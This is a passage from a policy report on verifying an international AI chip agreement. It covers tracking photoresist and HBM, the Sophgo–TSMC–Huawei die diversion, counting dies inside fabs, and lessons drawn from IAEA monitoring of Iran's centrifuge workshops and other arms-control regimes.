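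A large declared fab could also buy the resist and pass it on. If it made 500,000 wafers a year, it would need 8,750 kg for itself on the same assumptions. Buying another 420 kg to pass on would make it look as though 76% of its resist reached product wafers instead of 80%. Inspectors could easily mistake the difference for ordinary waste. They would have a better chance of noticing if they tracked individual bottles by batch number and watched the fab dispose of expired ones.

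### Counting memory against finished AI chips

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is easier to count than photoresist, because each chip model uses a fixed number of HBM stacks and the stacks remain in the finished processor. Most stacks go into AI chips, although some networking and scientific processors also use them. Inspectors could compare the number of stacks memory makers deliver with the number in finished processors.

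Suppose memory makers deliver six million stacks to packaging plants in a year. The plants ship 1.1 million processors with five stacks each, and inspectors watch workers destroy 200,000 faulty stacks. That accounts for 5.7 million stacks. If the plants' stocks have not changed, the other 300,000 are missing, enough for 60,000 processors. This check could expose an undeclared logic fab that bought its memory from a declared supplier, even if nobody had noticed the fab's machines or chemicals.

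Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* describes a rough public version of this calculation. It estimates how much HBM goes into chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, then subtracts that from world supply. In the last quarter of 2024 the remainder rose to about 38% of supply, which fits reports that Chinese companies were stockpiling HBM before American export controls took effect.

The remainder could also include unsold memory, errors in Epoch AI's estimates, and chips from companies it doesn't track, such as Huawei. Quarterly figures are particularly uncertain because Epoch AI has to guess when each company used its components. It also measures HBM in dollars, so it has to estimate prices as well as quantities. Inspectors with serial numbers and factory records could avoid most of these problems.

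Even perfect records from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron would leave several gaps:

- **Old stock.** HBM keeps for years, so a government could collect it before an agreement and use it later. Inspectors would need to find that stock at the start.
- **Reused memory.** Workers might remove stacks from old or broken AI chips, which is another reason to watch the destruction of failed processors.
- **Chips without HBM.** Groq's AI chips, for example, keep data in memory on the processor itself. A secret project could accept a less capable design that used ordinary memory.
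- **Unreported producers.** A new HBM factory could supply a secret chip fab without appearing in any established company's records.

### China's own suppliers

Tracking EUV resist would miss SMIC's current AI chips, because SMIC prints them with immersion DUV machines. These use argon fluoride (ArF) resist, which TrendForce says is used for chips from 7 nm to 65 nm, so an order could be for AI processors or car chips. Multi-patterning uses more resist per wafer, but inspectors would have to know how many wafers the fab made to notice the difference.

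An order for EUV resist from China would be much more informative, since no Chinese fab has a legal EUV machine. The buyer might be testing a machine like the prototype in Shenzhen. But a laboratory would need only small amounts, which it could buy through a university or a company in another country.

TrendForce's figures from December 2025 suggest that China remained heavily dependent on Japan. Chinese firms made less than 5% of the country's high-end resist in 2022, and China relied on Japanese suppliers for almost all its ArF resist. TrendForce also repeated officially unconfirmed claims that Japan had begun restricting resist sales to China. South Korea's experience shows how such restrictions could speed up the search for alternatives. According to ETNews, Dongjin Semichem began supplying immersion resist for Samsung's most advanced memory lines in late 2020, less than two years after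 Japan introduced its licences. Chinese firms would start from a weaker position but have a large domestic market.

China is also making some Japanese chemicals more expensive. In September 2026 it began requiring importers of Japanese dichlorosilane, a gas that fabs use to form thin films, to pay deposits of up to 99.2% (Chan and Yamaguchi, *Japan protests as China slaps new measures against its exports*, 2026). Beijing described this as a provisional response to unfairly low prices. The measure gives Chinese fabs a reason to buy from domestic suppliers, whose records Japan can't inspect.

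The United States restricted HBM exports to China in December 2024, which gave Chinese companies a similar reason to make their own. The memory maker CXMT has been developing HBM, and Huawei announced in September 2025 that its next Ascend chips would use HBM of its own design. The announcement does not show how many stacks a factory can make, but even amounts that are small compared with world production would matter. Huawei's Ascend 910C uses eight stacks, so a million unreported stacks would be enough for 125,000 accelerators. Inspectors would need access to CXMT's memory fabs and packaging partners before production reached that level, because afterwards they would have to estimate how many stacks had already been stockpiled.

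## The chips TSMC unknowingly made for Huawei

TSMC's fabs are among the best-known factories in the world. The United States banned TSMC from supplying Huawei in 2020, but Huawei still obtained millions of AI processor dies from these fabs in 2023 and 2024 through orders placed by another company. Inspectors who know where a fab is therefore still have to find out who receives its chips.

### Sophgo's orders

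The buyer was Sophgo, a Chinese designer of AI chips with ties to Bitmain, which makes bitcoin-mining machines. Sophgo was not on an American restricted list at the time, as Clarke notes in *TSMC cuts off Bitmain-related AI developer after Huawei find*. The House Select Committee on China (2026) wrote in a letter that Sophgo ordered roughly $500 million worth of wafers as if they were for its own products, then diverted them to Huawei. Sophgo denies ever doing business with Huawei.

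In October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart to study them, found a TSMC die inside Huawei's Ascend 910B processor. The discovery did not prove a violation, because TSMC might have made the die before the ban, as Tom's Hardware pointed out in *Huawei's latest AI processors were allegedly made by TSMC*. Reuters then reported that the die matched one Sophgo had ordered. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo and informed the American and Taiwanese governments, according to Evertiq's *Loopholes in US sanctions?*. TSMC told Washington only after TechInsights found the die.

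Huawei kept using the TSMC dies it already had after the shipments stopped. A year later, Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reported that TechInsights had found TSMC dies in several samples of the newer Ascend 910C, along with an older type of HBM. By August 2026, according to the House committee, TSMC faced a potential $1 billion penalty and had cut ties with other customers over similar concerns.

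### How many dies Huawei obtained

TechInsights' few samples could not show how many dies Huawei had, and published estimates differ widely:

- **October 2024:** Patel and colleagues wrote that Huawei had obtained "thousands" of advanced wafers through Sophgo and other Chinese design firms. They considered this a low volume compared with SMIC's production of the same chip.
- **2025:** Government officials told CSIS that TSMC had made more than 2 million Ascend 910B dies and that Huawei had all of them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*.
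- **August 2026:** The House committee referred to "millions" of dies. It took its $500 million figure from a later article by SemiAnalysis, the firm that had published the 2024 estimate.

The two later estimates are consistent with each other. If a 7 nm wafer cost about $10,000, Sophgo's $500 million would have bought 50,000 wafers, and 2 million dies would mean 40 working dies per wafer. At 60 H100-sized dies per wafer, the yield would be around 67%, which is plausible for a process TSMC had run for years. The 2024 estimate looks too low, because even 9,000 wafers would have provided at most 540,000 working dies.

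Two million dies are more than the 1.6 million that Huawei hopes to get from SMIC in 2026. Each Ascend 910C accelerator uses two dies, so they would be enough for up to a million accelerators. TSMC's sales records could presumably show the true number of dies, but they are not public.

### What TSMC could have noticed before shipping

Several useful facts existed before any wafer left Taiwan, though TSMC did not have all of them.

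| Fact | Who knew it | Why it did not stop the orders |
|---|---|---|
| The dies used a 7 nm process | TSMC | The rules depended on a chip's performance, and Sophgo was not a restricted buyer |
| The design closely resembled Huawei's Ascend 910 | TSMC had the means to find out, because it had made the Ascend 910 | The standard checks looked at specifications and buyers |
| Sophgo was spending about $500 million | TSMC | An AI chip designer might plausibly need that many wafers |
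| The chip's real performance | Its designers | A customer could give TSMC false specifications |
| What the finished package would contain | Whoever packaged the dies | TSMC shipped the dies unpackaged |

Sophgo's chip closely resembled a processor that TSMC had once made for Huawei, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC halts Ascend 910B shipments*. This was probably the best clue, and TSMC presumably still had the older layout and could have compared the two. But contracts can forbid a foundry from analysing a customer's design file, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) explains. Even with the file, a foundry may find it hard to work out how well a chip will perform.

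The size of the orders was another clue. Japanese officials ask where a chemical has gone when a company buys far more than its output requires. TSMC could similarly have asked Sophgo which products contained the 2 million dies it had ordered and who had bought them. Sophgo could have invented customers, but TSMC could have tried to contact them.

American guidance from October 2023 called for foundries to investigate any product with both HBM and more than 50 billion transistors. The bureau later concluded that chips with fewer transistors could still exceed its performance limits. A customer could also order a die with just under 50 billion transistors and hire another company to package it into a more powerful product. Packaging companies add the HBM, so a foundry that sold bare dies would never see it.

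### The American response

In January 2025 the bureau told foundries and packaging companies to treat every logic chip made on a 14/16 nm process or below as a restricted AI chip unless they could show otherwise. A foundry knows which process it is using without asking the customer, so customers now gain little by giving it a false specification. The bureau also added 16 more organisations to its Entity List, 14 in China and two in Singapore.

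The foundry could overcome the presumption if the government trusted the chip's designer, or if an approved packaging company attested that the finished package had fewer than 30 billion transistors. For packages without HBM, the limit would rise to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures*.

These rules would have made Sophgo's purchases much harder, but they still depended on knowing who was behind a company. Designers based in Taiwan and certain allied countries received provisional trust if they had no Chinese parent and agreed to report information about their orders. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) extended their deadline to apply for full approval from April 2026 to the end of the year. A front company with well-hidden owners might have used the extra time to place orders.

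The rules also became uncertain in May 2025, when the Bureau of Industry and Security announced that it would not enforce a related rule on AI exports. The House committee worried that foundries might think the checks on their customers had lapsed too, although it believed TSMC was still following them. The bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) ended the uncertainty in November by formally withdrawing the related rule and tightening the checks. The exceptions now depend more on where the designer and its ultimate parent are based, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). One aim was to stop Chinese firms from ordering through shell companies in other countries, as 이 (2026) reports in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*.

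A source told Reuters that some Chinese AI chip designers could still use TSMC's 7 nm process until the new rules took effect on 19 November. The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026) reports that TSMC then halted affected orders at 16 nm and below unless the customer obtained an American licence. TSMC now looks more closely at customers' parent companies, major shareholders, packaging providers and shipping routes, including for orders placed through intermediaries in places like Taiwan, Japan and the United States.

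Shipping routes and packaging plants may be the most useful of these, because TSMC can check them against physical deliveries. Ownership records may not show who controls a company, as with the equipment maker SiCarrier.

### Counting wafers and dies inside a fab

Inspectors working under an international agreement could learn much more than TSMC's compliance staff can from a customer's paperwork. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists fab inspections among ten ways to check compliance. The inspectors would determine how many chips a fab made and whether those chips followed any agreed hardware rules.

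Inspectors would need a declaration for each design before production began, giving the die's size and transistor count, its intended memory, the packaging plant and the final buyer. They could then check that the masks in use belonged to a declared design. Software on a sealed computer could compare each new layout with those of restricted chips and report only a similarity score. This check might have caught Sophgo's order before TSMC made any wafers. A customer trying to evade it could rearrange the layout to lower the score, but would have to pay for the redesign and test it.

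Once production starts, inspectors can count what enters and leaves each stage. The example below follows 1,000 wafers, with 60 dies on each and a 50% yield.

| Stage | Enters | Leaves | Difference to explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafer processing | 1,000 blank wafers | 970 finished wafers | 30 broken or scrapped wafers |
| Electrical testing | 58,200 dies | 29,100 working dies | 29,100 rejects |
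| Packaging | 29,100 dies | 28,500 processors | 600 packaging failures |

The easiest way for the fab to cheat is to label working dies as defective and remove them later. By reporting a yield of 45% instead of 50%, it could hide 2,910 working dies for every 1,000 wafers. A fab starting 10,000 wafers a month could hide about 350,000 dies a year this way, and inspectors might find nothing odd about a 45% yield.

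To prevent this, inspectors could test a random sample of rejects. About 9% of the reject pile would work, so testing 25 dies would give a 90% chance of finding at least one working die. Inspectors would need their own test equipment, because the fab could adjust its testers to fail good dies. Watching workers crush every reject would be safer, since a die that fails Nvidia's standards may still be usable in a slower processor.

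Cameras could cover the places where wafers enter, where workers store rejects and where finished dies leave. They would not need to point at the processing machines, whose settings a foundry most wants to protect. Unannounced visits would help because wafers take so long to process. If processing takes three months, a fab that starts 10,000 wafers a month has about 30,000 inside at any time, too many to hide when an inspector arrives. Wasil and colleagues also recommend that inspectors talk regularly with employees, since an employer might stop its staff from contacting inspectors on their own.

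Floor area and machine numbers give a rough check on the declared total. By the earlier rule of thumb, a cleanroom of 20,000 square metres could process between 10,000 and 20,000 wafers a month. Two EUV machines at the middle rate estimated earlier could finish about 14,000. If the fab declared 25,000, the inspectors would know that some figures were wrong or that the fab was sending wafers elsewhere for processing.

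A declaration of 8,000 wafers a month would be harder to assess. The fab might have too few orders, or it might be secretly making another 6,000 wafers a month, enough for 180,000 working dies. Inspectors would need the machines' exposure counts to tell the difference.

This counting alone would not have exposed Sophgo, because TSMC had a valid order for every die it shipped, so the chip balance for its fabs would have shown nothing missing. Inspectors would have had to follow the dies to the packaging plant and then to the data centre, where they would have found Huawei's processors instead of Sophgo's.

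### Fingerprints of TSMC's chip records

Tracking individual dies requires a way to tell them apart, and Naci Cankaya argues in *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips* that TSMC almost certainly has one. Chipmakers commonly give each die an electronic chip ID that records its production lot, wafer and position on the wafer. A machine writes the ID during testing, before the die leaves the fab, by blowing tiny fuses in the silicon. Cankaya infers from industry practice that TSMC does this and keeps the records.

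An inspector can read the ID through test pins on the circuit board without opening the chip's package. The owner could corrupt the ID by blowing more fuses, but could not set a new one of their choice without opening the package and rebuilding part of the circuit with an ion beam. Doing that to thousands of chips would take a lot of work.

Cankaya worries that an insider could alter the records to help smugglers. In August 2025 Taiwanese authorities detained three people, including current and former TSMC employees, over the alleged theft of secrets about its 2 nm process. He therefore wants TSMC to publish a cryptographic fingerprint of its records, using a structure called a Merkle tree. The fingerprint comes from a hash function, which turns any data into a short string. Changing one character of the data gives a completely different string, and in practice nobody can find other data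 that produces the same string.

Suppose TSMC has made only four chips:

1. It hashes each chip's record separately, which gives the strings A, B, C and D.
2. It joins A to B and hashes the pair to get AB, then does the same with C and D to get CD.
3. It joins AB to CD and hashes them to get a single string, the root.
4. It publishes the root and keeps everything else private.

Suppose an inspector finds the third chip in a warehouse and reads its ID. TSMC gives the inspector that chip's record and the strings D and AB. The inspector hashes the record to get C, combines it with D to get CD, and combines that with AB. If the result matches the published root, the record existed in this exact form when TSMC published the root. The inspector has not seen the other three chips' records. With a billion chips, TSMC would have to supply only about 30 strings.

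If an employee had deleted the third chip's record, TSMC's files would no longer produce the published root. Checking TSMC's backups against the root would show which was genuine, though the root itself could not restore the missing record. Outsiders would have to keep their own copies of the root so that nobody could quietly replace it.

TSMC would also need to add a long random number to each record before hashing it. Chip IDs follow a pattern, so without the random number, an inspector who received string D could hash likely IDs until one matched and learn about a chip TSMC had not meant to reveal.

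### What the fingerprint cannot prove

A hash tree protects TSMC's records from later changes but can't show whether they were accurate when TSMC entered them. If TSMC left out 10,000 chips from the beginning, the root would still match its incomplete records. Cankaya considers this threat somewhat contrived for chips that already exist, because someone would have had to plan secret production before governments had much reason to want it, and then keep potential whistleblowers quiet.

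That is a reasonable argument for publishing a root soon, but it is weaker for chips made after an agreement begins, when a government would have an obvious motive to leave some out. Inspectors on the testing floor could check that the number of new records matched the number of dies. In the example above, 970 wafers should produce 58,200 records, including one for each reject. If inspectors later found a chip with a readable ID and no record, they would have strong evidence of undeclared production.

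The records also cannot show where a chip is now. In this case, an accurate record would have led to Sophgo, not Huawei. It would still have helped the investigation, because TSMC could have used an ID from the die in Huawei's processor to trace it directly to the production lot and the customer. TSMC would also have known at once whether it made the die before the 2020 ban.

Cankaya cites a 2019 proposal by Zhang and Guin for tracking chips further through the supply chain. Each company would sign a chip's ID when handing it over, so inspectors could see who last accepted responsibility for a missing chip. But a front company would sign for its dies just as an honest customer would, so inspectors would still have to find the chips at the end of the chain.

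### Protecting the fab's secrets

Counting dies would reveal some of a foundry's most valuable information. Anyone who saw 58,200 dies enter testing and 29,100 leave could calculate the yield, and a rival could learn from order sizes how many processors Nvidia plans to sell. TSMC would have good reason to fear leaks from an inspection team that included people from competing countries.

One solution would be to keep the detailed figures inside the fab. Inspectors would do their calculations on computers that never left the site, and report only whether the totals agreed and the size of any discrepancy. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Oxford, suggests using neutral third-party verifiers and sharing data in ways that preserve privacy.

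Their paper is mainly about whether a chip is what its maker claims, since someone could tamper with it at any point from design to production. They find that no single technique protects well enough, and recommend several layers of checks, with the strictest for the most important chips. The same approach would suit an agreement on AI. Inspectors might follow every die on a 5 nm line that makes data-centre processors, but check only the masks and wafer totals on a 28 nm line that makes car chips.

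A fab could use a cryptographic technique called a zero-knowledge proof to show that its working dies and rejects added up to the number tested, without revealing any of the three figures to the verifiers. The proof would show only that the figures were consistent with each other, so somebody would still have to compare them with the dies on the testing floor.

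## Iran's centrifuge workshops, and the limits of watching equipment makers

No international body has yet inspected chipmaking machines, but from 2016 to 2021 inspectors monitored the machines that Iran used to make centrifuges. A centrifuge spins uranium gas so fast that the heavier molecules drift outwards, leaving the gas near the centre slightly richer in uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. Passing the gas through many centrifuges raises the share of uranium-235 further, to below 5% for most power stations or around 90% for weapons. The same centrifuges can enrich uranium for either purpose, much as one EUV machine can print chips for phones or data centres.

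In July 2015 Iran agreed with six powers, including the United States and China, to limit uranium enrichment in return for relief from sanctions. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, checked that Iran complied. Iran could have equipped a secret plant with centrifuges that nobody had counted, so the deal covered making centrifuges as well as using them.

### What the 2015 deal monitored

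Every centrifuge contains a rotor tube, the thin-walled cylinder that spins. Some designs join several tubes with flexible sections called bellows. EEAS's *Annex I*, the nuclear part of the deal, which the European Union's diplomatic service publishes, required four steps for 20 years:

1. Iran would give the agency an inventory of every rotor tube and bellows, and report any changes.
2. Inspectors would count and number them all, including those inside centrifuges.
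3. Iran would declare every site and machine that made them. These machines shape metal tubes or wind carbon fibre around a form called a mandrel.
4. Inspectors would use cameras and seals to monitor the machines continuously.

The inventory works like a chip balance. Suppose inspectors count 1,000 tubes, their cameras record workers making 200 more, and the inspectors watch workers crush 50 broken ones. There should be 1,150 left, so a count of 1,100 would mean 50 were missing. But each total builds on the one before, so if the cameras fail for a month, every later total is uncertain too. Inspectors therefore try hard to preserve continuity of knowledge.

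An equivalent rule for EUV machines would cover the mirrors inside them and the equipment Zeiss uses to polish and coat those mirrors. It would have the same weakness as Iran's third step, which depended on Iran declaring all its workshops. Two other parts of the deal could have helped reveal an undeclared workshop.

One was 25 years of monitoring uranium ore concentrate, the powder that mills produce from mined ore. Inspectors would verify how much Iran made or imported and check that all of it went to a declared conversion plant, which turns it into the gas that centrifuges need. If 20 tonnes left a mill and only 15 arrived, inspectors would know to look for the other 5, even without knowing where a secret plant was. Every enrichment method needs uranium, so Iran could not avoid this check by switching methods. An equally dependable check is hard to find in chipmaking, because fabs can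 avoid EUV resist by using older machines and some AI chips work without HBM.

The other was a channel for buying equipment from abroad. It covered manufacturing equipment and parts with both nuclear and ordinary uses, according to King's College London's *The Iranian nuclear procurement channel*. The exporting country sent a proposal to the UN Security Council, a commission of the deal's members assessed it, and the council made its decision based on the commission's recommendation (Procurement Working Group, *Information on the Procurement Channel*, 2016). The working group that examined proposals met every three weeks, under rules that EEAS (2016) published. Iran's atomic energy organisation had to certify how its nuclear programme would use the goods.

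A channel like this makes any purchase outside it suspicious. The Washington Institute reports that in April 2018 the United Arab Emirates told the UN it had seized four shipments of dual-use goods for Iran between May 2016 and December 2017. They included 40 pieces of tungsten and ten capacitors. The seizures show that customs officers could catch some purchases outside the channel, but not how many they missed. Article VI of MIRI's treaty would create a similar approval system for chipmaking equipment.

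| Measure | Planned duration | Planned end |
|---|---|---|
| Purchasing channel | 10 years | October 2025 |
| Ban on enrichment methods other than centrifuges | 10 years | January 2026 |
| Enrichment only at Natanz | 15 years | January 2031 |
| Monitoring of rotor tubes, bellows and the machines that make them | 20 years | January 2036 |
| Monitoring of ore concentrate | 25 years | January 2041 |

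The procurement channel would have closed before workshop monitoring ended, because the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231* (2015) set all its provisions to expire ten years after the deal's adoption. Inspectors would then have monitored the declared workshops for another decade without seeing the import applications that might point to an undeclared one. An agreement on AI chips should keep both measures in force for the same period.

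### How the agency lost track

The United States left the deal in May 2018. A year later Iran began to abandon its commitments in stages, and on 23 February 2021 it stopped carrying them out altogether. The monitoring of rotor tubes, planned for 20 years, had lasted about five.

At first the damage seemed reversible. Iran let the agency's cameras keep running and inspectors service them every three months, but it kept the recordings in Iran under seal. If the deal were revived, inspectors could watch the footage and update their inventory.

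In June 2021, someone attacked a centrifuge workshop at Karaj, near Tehran, and destroyed one of the four cameras there. When inspectors examined the remains of the camera, its recording unit and storage were missing, according to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2021). Iran refused to let the agency install replacements that autumn and said it was investigating whether the attackers had used the cameras. The agency categorically rejected that idea.

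Iran allowed new cameras at Karaj in December 2021. In *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2022), dated 9 June, the IAEA reported that it could not be certain the workshop had made nothing in the meantime. A similar six-month gap at ASML's assembly plant would cover about 24 EUV machines at its 2025 rate of sales. Zeiss, the airlines and the chipmakers would have their own records, so inspectors would have a better chance of reconstructing what happened than they did in Iran, where the government controlled nearly all the evidence.

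Iran opened new workshops at Isfahan and Natanz with the agency's cameras inside, then asked the agency to remove the cameras. Inspectors took down all 27 between 9 and 11 June 2022. The agency thought it might still recover from the gap in monitoring if it could put them back within three to four weeks.

By September more than 12 weeks had passed. The agency set out what it would now need in IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2022), its next quarterly report:

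- all of Iran's records for the unmonitored period, and a way to check that they were consistent
- wider inspection rights, including under the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors access beyond declared nuclear plants
- proof that the sealed recordings were complete and accurate

Even then, the agency expected "considerable challenges" in confirming Iran's declared number of centrifuges. Reviewing the recordings alone would have been a big job, with about a year and a half of footage, according to the Institute for Science and International Security (2022), an American research group. The agency also could not tell how many tubes Iran was making from carbon fibre that inspectors had never monitored, so counting the declared fibre would not have given a reliable total.

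IAEA inspectors continued to visit the enrichment plants during these years. The three operating plants held more than 20,000 centrifuges before June 2025, and the agency last visited them between 27 May and 11 June of that year. But it had last verified centrifuge manufacturing in February 2021, so it had a good count of the centrifuges at declared sites but could not know how many others existed. By September 2025 the agency had concluded that it could never restore continuity of knowledge about Iran's production and stocks of centrifuges, rotors, bellows and ore concentrate, according to its *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025).

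### The position in 2026

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined in before the fighting stopped on 24 June. The strikes hit workshops in Tehran and Isfahan and destroyed two buildings at Karaj. They made the missing inventory more important, because nobody outside Iran could say how many rotors and machines had been elsewhere. On the first day of the attacks, Iran's foreign minister had told the agency that Iran would take "special measures" to protect its nuclear equipment.

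Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA in July 2025. In late August Britain, France and Germany triggered the return of older UN sanctions, which require Iran to stop enrichment entirely and came back into force a month later. On paper, Iran now faces a stricter limit than the deal set, but inspectors have far less ability to check it. In June 2026, about three months after another round of American and Israeli attacks began, the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) confirmed that the agency had no information on Iran's current stock of centrifuges or on whether it was still making them.

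Satellite images have not filled the gap. The Institute for Science and International Security (2026) notes that the agency reported the second strike on Karaj but not the condition of the known manufacturing sites. The institute's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* identifies a tunnel complex under Pickaxe Mountain as a place where Iran might rebuild its centrifuge industry. Images can show work at the tunnel entrances, but not whether there are rotor machines inside.

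On 12 June 2025 Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. IAEA inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing began that day. In November 2026 the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

Iran told the agency that month that it could not discuss inspections while the United States was threatening to attack (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed while it is under threat*, 2026). Western governments accused it of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, 2026). Both may be right. A government that fears air strikes has reason to hide its equipment, and so does one that wants a bomb, so the refusal does little to show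 whether Iran wants one.

### Missile-plant gates and Iraq's magnets

The 1987 treaty that banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles used a simpler method to monitor factories. American inspectors lived beside the Soviet plant at Votkinsk, which had assembled a banned missile and still made a legal one with a similar first stage. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Each side could keep up to 30 people at the other's plant around the clock for 13 years, checking any vehicle big enough to carry a banned missile. The inspectors did not enter the production halls, so each country could keep most of its plant's secrets.

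Gate monitoring would work well at ASML's assembly plant, because an EUV machine fills several cargo planes, but it would work badly at a fab. The small hidden fab in earlier examples makes 720,000 dies a year, which would take up about half a cubic metre if stacked without packing material, roughly the boot of a large car. Inspectors also have to know where a plant is before they can monitor its gate.

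Iraq showed in the 1980s how a country could avoid export controls by choosing an older method. The controls concentrated on modern enrichment technology such as centrifuges, but Iraq's main effort used calutrons, large machines that separate uranium by bending beams of charged atoms with magnets. The United States had used calutrons for the Hiroshima bomb and then abandoned them as inefficient. Much of the design was public, and Iraq could make many of the parts itself.

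Agency inspectors visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites throughout this period, but the agency learned the scale of the calutron programme only after the 1991 Gulf War, when inspectors with much stronger powers photographed lorries carrying the huge magnets away from a military base. Older lithography machines offer chipmakers a similar second route, although SMIC uses them openly.

The 2015 deal included a ten-year ban on enriching uranium by any method except gas centrifuges. It explicitly listed electromagnetic separation, the process calutrons use, among the banned methods. An AI chip agreement could similarly ban making AI chips by any lithography method it did not list, so that inspectors would not have to predict which alternative a cheat might choose. Inspectors would still need a way to detect the use of an unlisted method.

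### Baker's scheme for AI chips

In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) asks how far methods like these could support an agreement on AI. He focuses on training runs that need large numbers of specialised chips, and on verification features built into the chips. Inspectors would have to detect three kinds of cheating: sending advanced chips to undeclared places, running them there, and tampering with the chips at declared sites. His hypothetical scheme uses at least three layers of inspection, so a cheat who got past one would still face the others.

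Every chip starts in a fab, so his first task extends naturally to fabs and their suppliers. The table shows how some of the nuclear methods he reviews could apply to fabs and suppliers, with illustrative examples.

| Nuclear method | Possible use in chipmaking |
|---|---|
| Declarations and material accounts | Governments report fabs, lithography machines and wafer output |
| Numbered items | Inspectors number each machine and its main modules, and each die carries an ID |
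| Checks on a plant's design | Inspectors compare a fab with its plans and look for connected buildings |
| Cameras and seals | Inspectors monitor machines and rejected dies between visits |
| Gate monitoring | Inspectors count machines leaving the toolmaker |
| Procurement monitoring | Toolmakers report every order and final customer |
| Intelligence and challenge inspections | Inspectors visit suspected undeclared fabs |

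Baker is cautiously optimistic. He finds that the strongest widely used nuclear verification systems have no known major failures and that they detected the few known attempts at serious violations. Weaker systems did fail. The agency's older inspections focused on declared sites and repeatedly missed undeclared ones, and Iraq came close to building a bomb despite them. The stronger systems' record is encouraging, but it covers few attempts and would not include violations that nobody discovered.

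Since 2021, the agency's monitoring has failed in a different way. Iran openly ended the arrangement rather than secretly evading the cameras in its workshops, and inspectors then lost most of the value of five years of counting. Better cameras would not have solved this problem, so an AI chip agreement needs rules for what happens when a party withdraws access.

Baker recommends starting with a limited system that governments could expand quickly if they became more worried about AI. Nuclear inspections grew this way, from research reactors to all of a country's nuclear plants. Iran's case strengthens his argument, since inspectors who start late may never be able to determine what a country already had. A register of EUV machines would be a good first step while there are only a few hundred and ASML can still account for them. But it should not create false confidence, as inspections of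 Iraq's declared sites did.

### How well the comparison holds

Uranium is much easier to detect than a chip. It leaves tiny particles wherever people process it, and inspectors can collect them with a cloth. In April 2021, samples from a plant at Natanz showed enrichment of up to 63%, slightly above the 60% Iran had announced. AI processors would leave no comparable trace in a room, even if it had once held 10,000 of them. Fabs are easier to find than the chips themselves because they need a cleanroom, special gases and many kinds of foreign machines. Iran, by contrast, made its own centrifuges and installed more than 1,000 of them under a mountain at Fordow. Fabs will become harder to find as China learns to make more of its own equipment.

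Commercial secrecy is probably a bigger obstacle for chips than it was for centrifuges. The 2015 deal called for the agency to protect Iran's industrial secrets, but Iran had no competitors looking to copy its centrifuges and take its customers, whereas TSMC's rivals would gain a great deal from its production data. Baker replies that governments have accepted worse risks, noting that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. They did so because they feared nuclear war, and he acknowledges that governments currently give AI security a lower priority.

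Iran's complaints also suggest that inspections might help an enemy choose targets. Its suspicions about the Karaj cameras may have been unfounded or insincere, but bombs later hit several workshops that the agency knew about. Taiwan or China could reasonably ask who would see an inspector's map of its fabs. Keeping the most sensitive details on computers inside each fab would help, although the locations of large fabs are already well known.

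If an agreement concentrates on EUV machines, the number of sites to monitor is manageable. Iran has declared 22 nuclear facilities and one smaller location. In 2025 the agency put the cost of verifying the deal and applying the Additional Protocol there at €10.4 million a year, well under a tenth of the price of one EUV machine. Baker estimates that inspecting large data centres would cost about as much as governments already accept for nuclear inspections, or less. It would cost more to follow immersion DUV machines through ordinary chip factories, or to trace millions of processors rather than Iran's 20,000 installed centrifuges.

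The comparison is weakest on technical change. In 2025 Iran was still running the IR-1, a centrifuge based on a design from the 1970s. The deal could list each permitted model by name and require approval before Iran built a prototype of a new one, though by 2022 Iran was testing three models that were not on the list. Chipmakers introduce new processes every few years, so a chip agreement would need a technical committee that could update its definitions without renegotiating the treaty.

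The amount of uranium in a bomb also changes little from year to year, while better algorithms keep reducing the number of chips needed for a given AI system. A fixed limit on missing chips would therefore soon be too high.

How long a violation takes depends on where in the supply chain it starts. Building a fab takes two years or more, which gives inspectors plenty of time to notice the machines arriving. Once the small hidden fab was running at full output, it would take about eight months to make 500,000 processors, the top of Scher's range for unmonitored chips. A secret project that already had 10,000 H100s could break the treaty's limit on training in little more than a day.

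The deal's procedure for visiting a suspicious site could take up to 24 days: 14 to negotiate access, seven for the other members to advise, and three for Iran to act on the advice. Inspectors looking for uranium could tolerate some delay because traces of it are hard to remove completely. A fab's owner would struggle to dismantle and hide a 180-tonne EUV machine in that time, but the owner of a stockpile of finished chips could move them by lorry well before inspectors arrived.
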